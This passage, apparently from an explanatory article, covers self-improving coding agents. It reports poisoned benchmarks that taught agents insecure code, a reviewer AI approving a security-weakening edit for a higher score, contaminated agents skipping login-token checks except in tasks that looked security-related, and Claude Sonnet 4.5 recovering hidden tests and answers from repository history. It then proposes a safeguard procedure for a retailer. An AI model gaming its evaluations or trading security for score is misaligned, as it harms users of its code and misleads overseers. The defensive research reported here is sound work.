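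Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, told to veto anything that weakened security. It approved the first edit, reasoning that the agent would fail its tests if it kept the check. After that edit, about half of the solutions to neutral tasks were insecure. At the next edit, the reviewer refused to trade security for a higher score, and all later solutions were secure. This is one run, but it suggests that a reviewer's veto is unreliable if the score can influence its decisions.

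An ordinary scanner or a person reading the edit could have caught the contamination, because the instructions and tools were readable text that openly turned off a well-known protection. A subtler flaw would be harder to spot, though the failed back-door experiments suggest it may also be harder to teach.

### Agents that learn to write secure code

Learning from failure can also make an agent's code safer, if security is part of what the agent learns from. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) began by showing that coding agents don't carry security lessons into new sessions on their own. The researchers gave Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the same model, tasks on which the agents wrote working but insecure code. When shown the failed security test, the agents fixed the flaw 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they made the same type of mistake in 26.7% of attempts,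 about as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (27.5%).

Supplying all 218 principles from a published guide to secure coding lowered this rate only to 24.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. The principles covered most of the flaws but were too general. Restating the relevant principle for the specific kind of code involved lowered the rate to 16.7%.

PRECEPT automates this restating. It starts from published principles, runs the agent on training tasks and diagnoses each failure. The relevant principle may be missing, the agent may have misapplied it or never opened it, or the principle may be so strict that the program rejects valid input. PRECEPT then revises the principle and reruns the agent with and without the revision. It accepts a revision only if the test results support it, and an AI reviewer can also reject it. With each library of principles, the share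 of programs that work must not fall clearly more than three percentage points below the original agent's share.

| | Without PRECEPT | With PRECEPT |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of flaw returns in a new session | 26.7% | 11.5% |
| Share of working programs that are secure | 79.7–81.9% | 97.1–98.5% |
| Share of all attempts that are both working and secure | 36.9–41.7% | 47.8–50.6% |

The last two rows come from kinds of task that PRECEPT had not trained on, and the ranges span the results for the three agents. The bottom row qualifies the one above it, because about half of the attempts produced no working program, with or without PRECEPT.

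The gains so far apply to short, single-function programs in Python. On 48 feature requests from real projects, only about 13% of the working code was secure, with or without the learned principles. Avoiding about half of the failures examined would have required knowing how the project enforces security, and the agents rarely went back to the principles once they started editing. Each agent had only one training run, which took at least 35,600 executions. Using the finished library roughly doubled the text the agent had to read.

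PRECEPT also assumes that the tasks and tests are trustworthy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor whose tests favoured insecure code could get a harmful principle accepted. The library would then spread that principle as efficiently as it spreads sound ones.

### A procedure for the retailer

If Ben wants the retailer's agent to improve its own scaffold, he can let it edit a separate copy while the live agent runs from an approved version that it cannot change. The procedure proposed below is based on these experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

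1. **Version the scaffold.** Ben stores the prompts, tools, notes and settings together in a repository and records which model they ran with. For each edit, he also records which tasks and logs prompted it, so that he can find every edit that followed from a bad task.
2. **Vet the tasks.** He keeps his own copy of each benchmark and checks where it came from. For tasks that involve security, someone who has not seen the expected answer writes a secure solution. If it fails, the task may be teaching the agent something harmful.
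3. **Apply a security veto.** Fixed tests and a scanner check every proposed version, and any failure rules it out, whatever its score. The agent has no permission to edit the veto, the benchmark or the scoring.
4. **Read the edit.** A person reads each change to the scaffold before it goes live.
5. **Test on held-out tasks.** The new version and the trusted one do the same unfamiliar tasks, and Ben compares how often each writes insecure code.
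6. **Keep a trusted earlier version.** Ben stores it where no agent can change it and practises restoring it.

The vetting should also cover what the agent can access beyond the tasks themselves. While preparing their experiments, Roesner and Kohno noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recovered the hidden tests and reference answers from the history of the benchmark's repository. The Hyperagents team confirmed the leak, and the DGM had the same one. A high score is weak evidence of an agent's ability if the agent found the answers.

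A veto works better than adding security to the score. Suppose a secure version of SICA passes 40% of a poisoned benchmark and an insecure version passes all of it. The insecure version's utility is 0.3 higher (0.5 × 0.6). If Ben added a security term worth up to 0.2, the insecure version would still win by 0.1, even if the secure version got the full 0.2 and the insecure version got none. A veto would exclude the insecure version. But a false alarm from the scanner would block a good edit, so Ben needs a way to correct the rule itself, separately from the decision on any one edit.

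Reading every scaffold edit takes much less time than reading every product change. SICA went through 15 rounds in its whole run, and the MOSS repair added 177 lines. If the retailer's agent proposes two scaffold edits a week and each takes an hour to read, a reviewer spends two hours a week on edits that affect all 150 of that week's product changes.

The held-out tasks should look like ordinary work. Some contaminated agents skipped the signature check on login tokens in neutral tasks but performed it whenever the task's name suggested security, so a contaminated agent can pass a test whose purpose is obvious. Ben should also draw these tasks from a different source than the practice tasks, because otherwise both sets could come from the same poisoned source.

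If Ben discovers contamination, he should return to the version from before the agent first saw the suspect tasks. MOSS would restore the most recent version that ran without errors, but that version may already be contaminated. Restoring the scaffold doesn't repair the product changes the agent made in the meantime, but Ben could use the provenance records to identify which of them came from contaminated versions.
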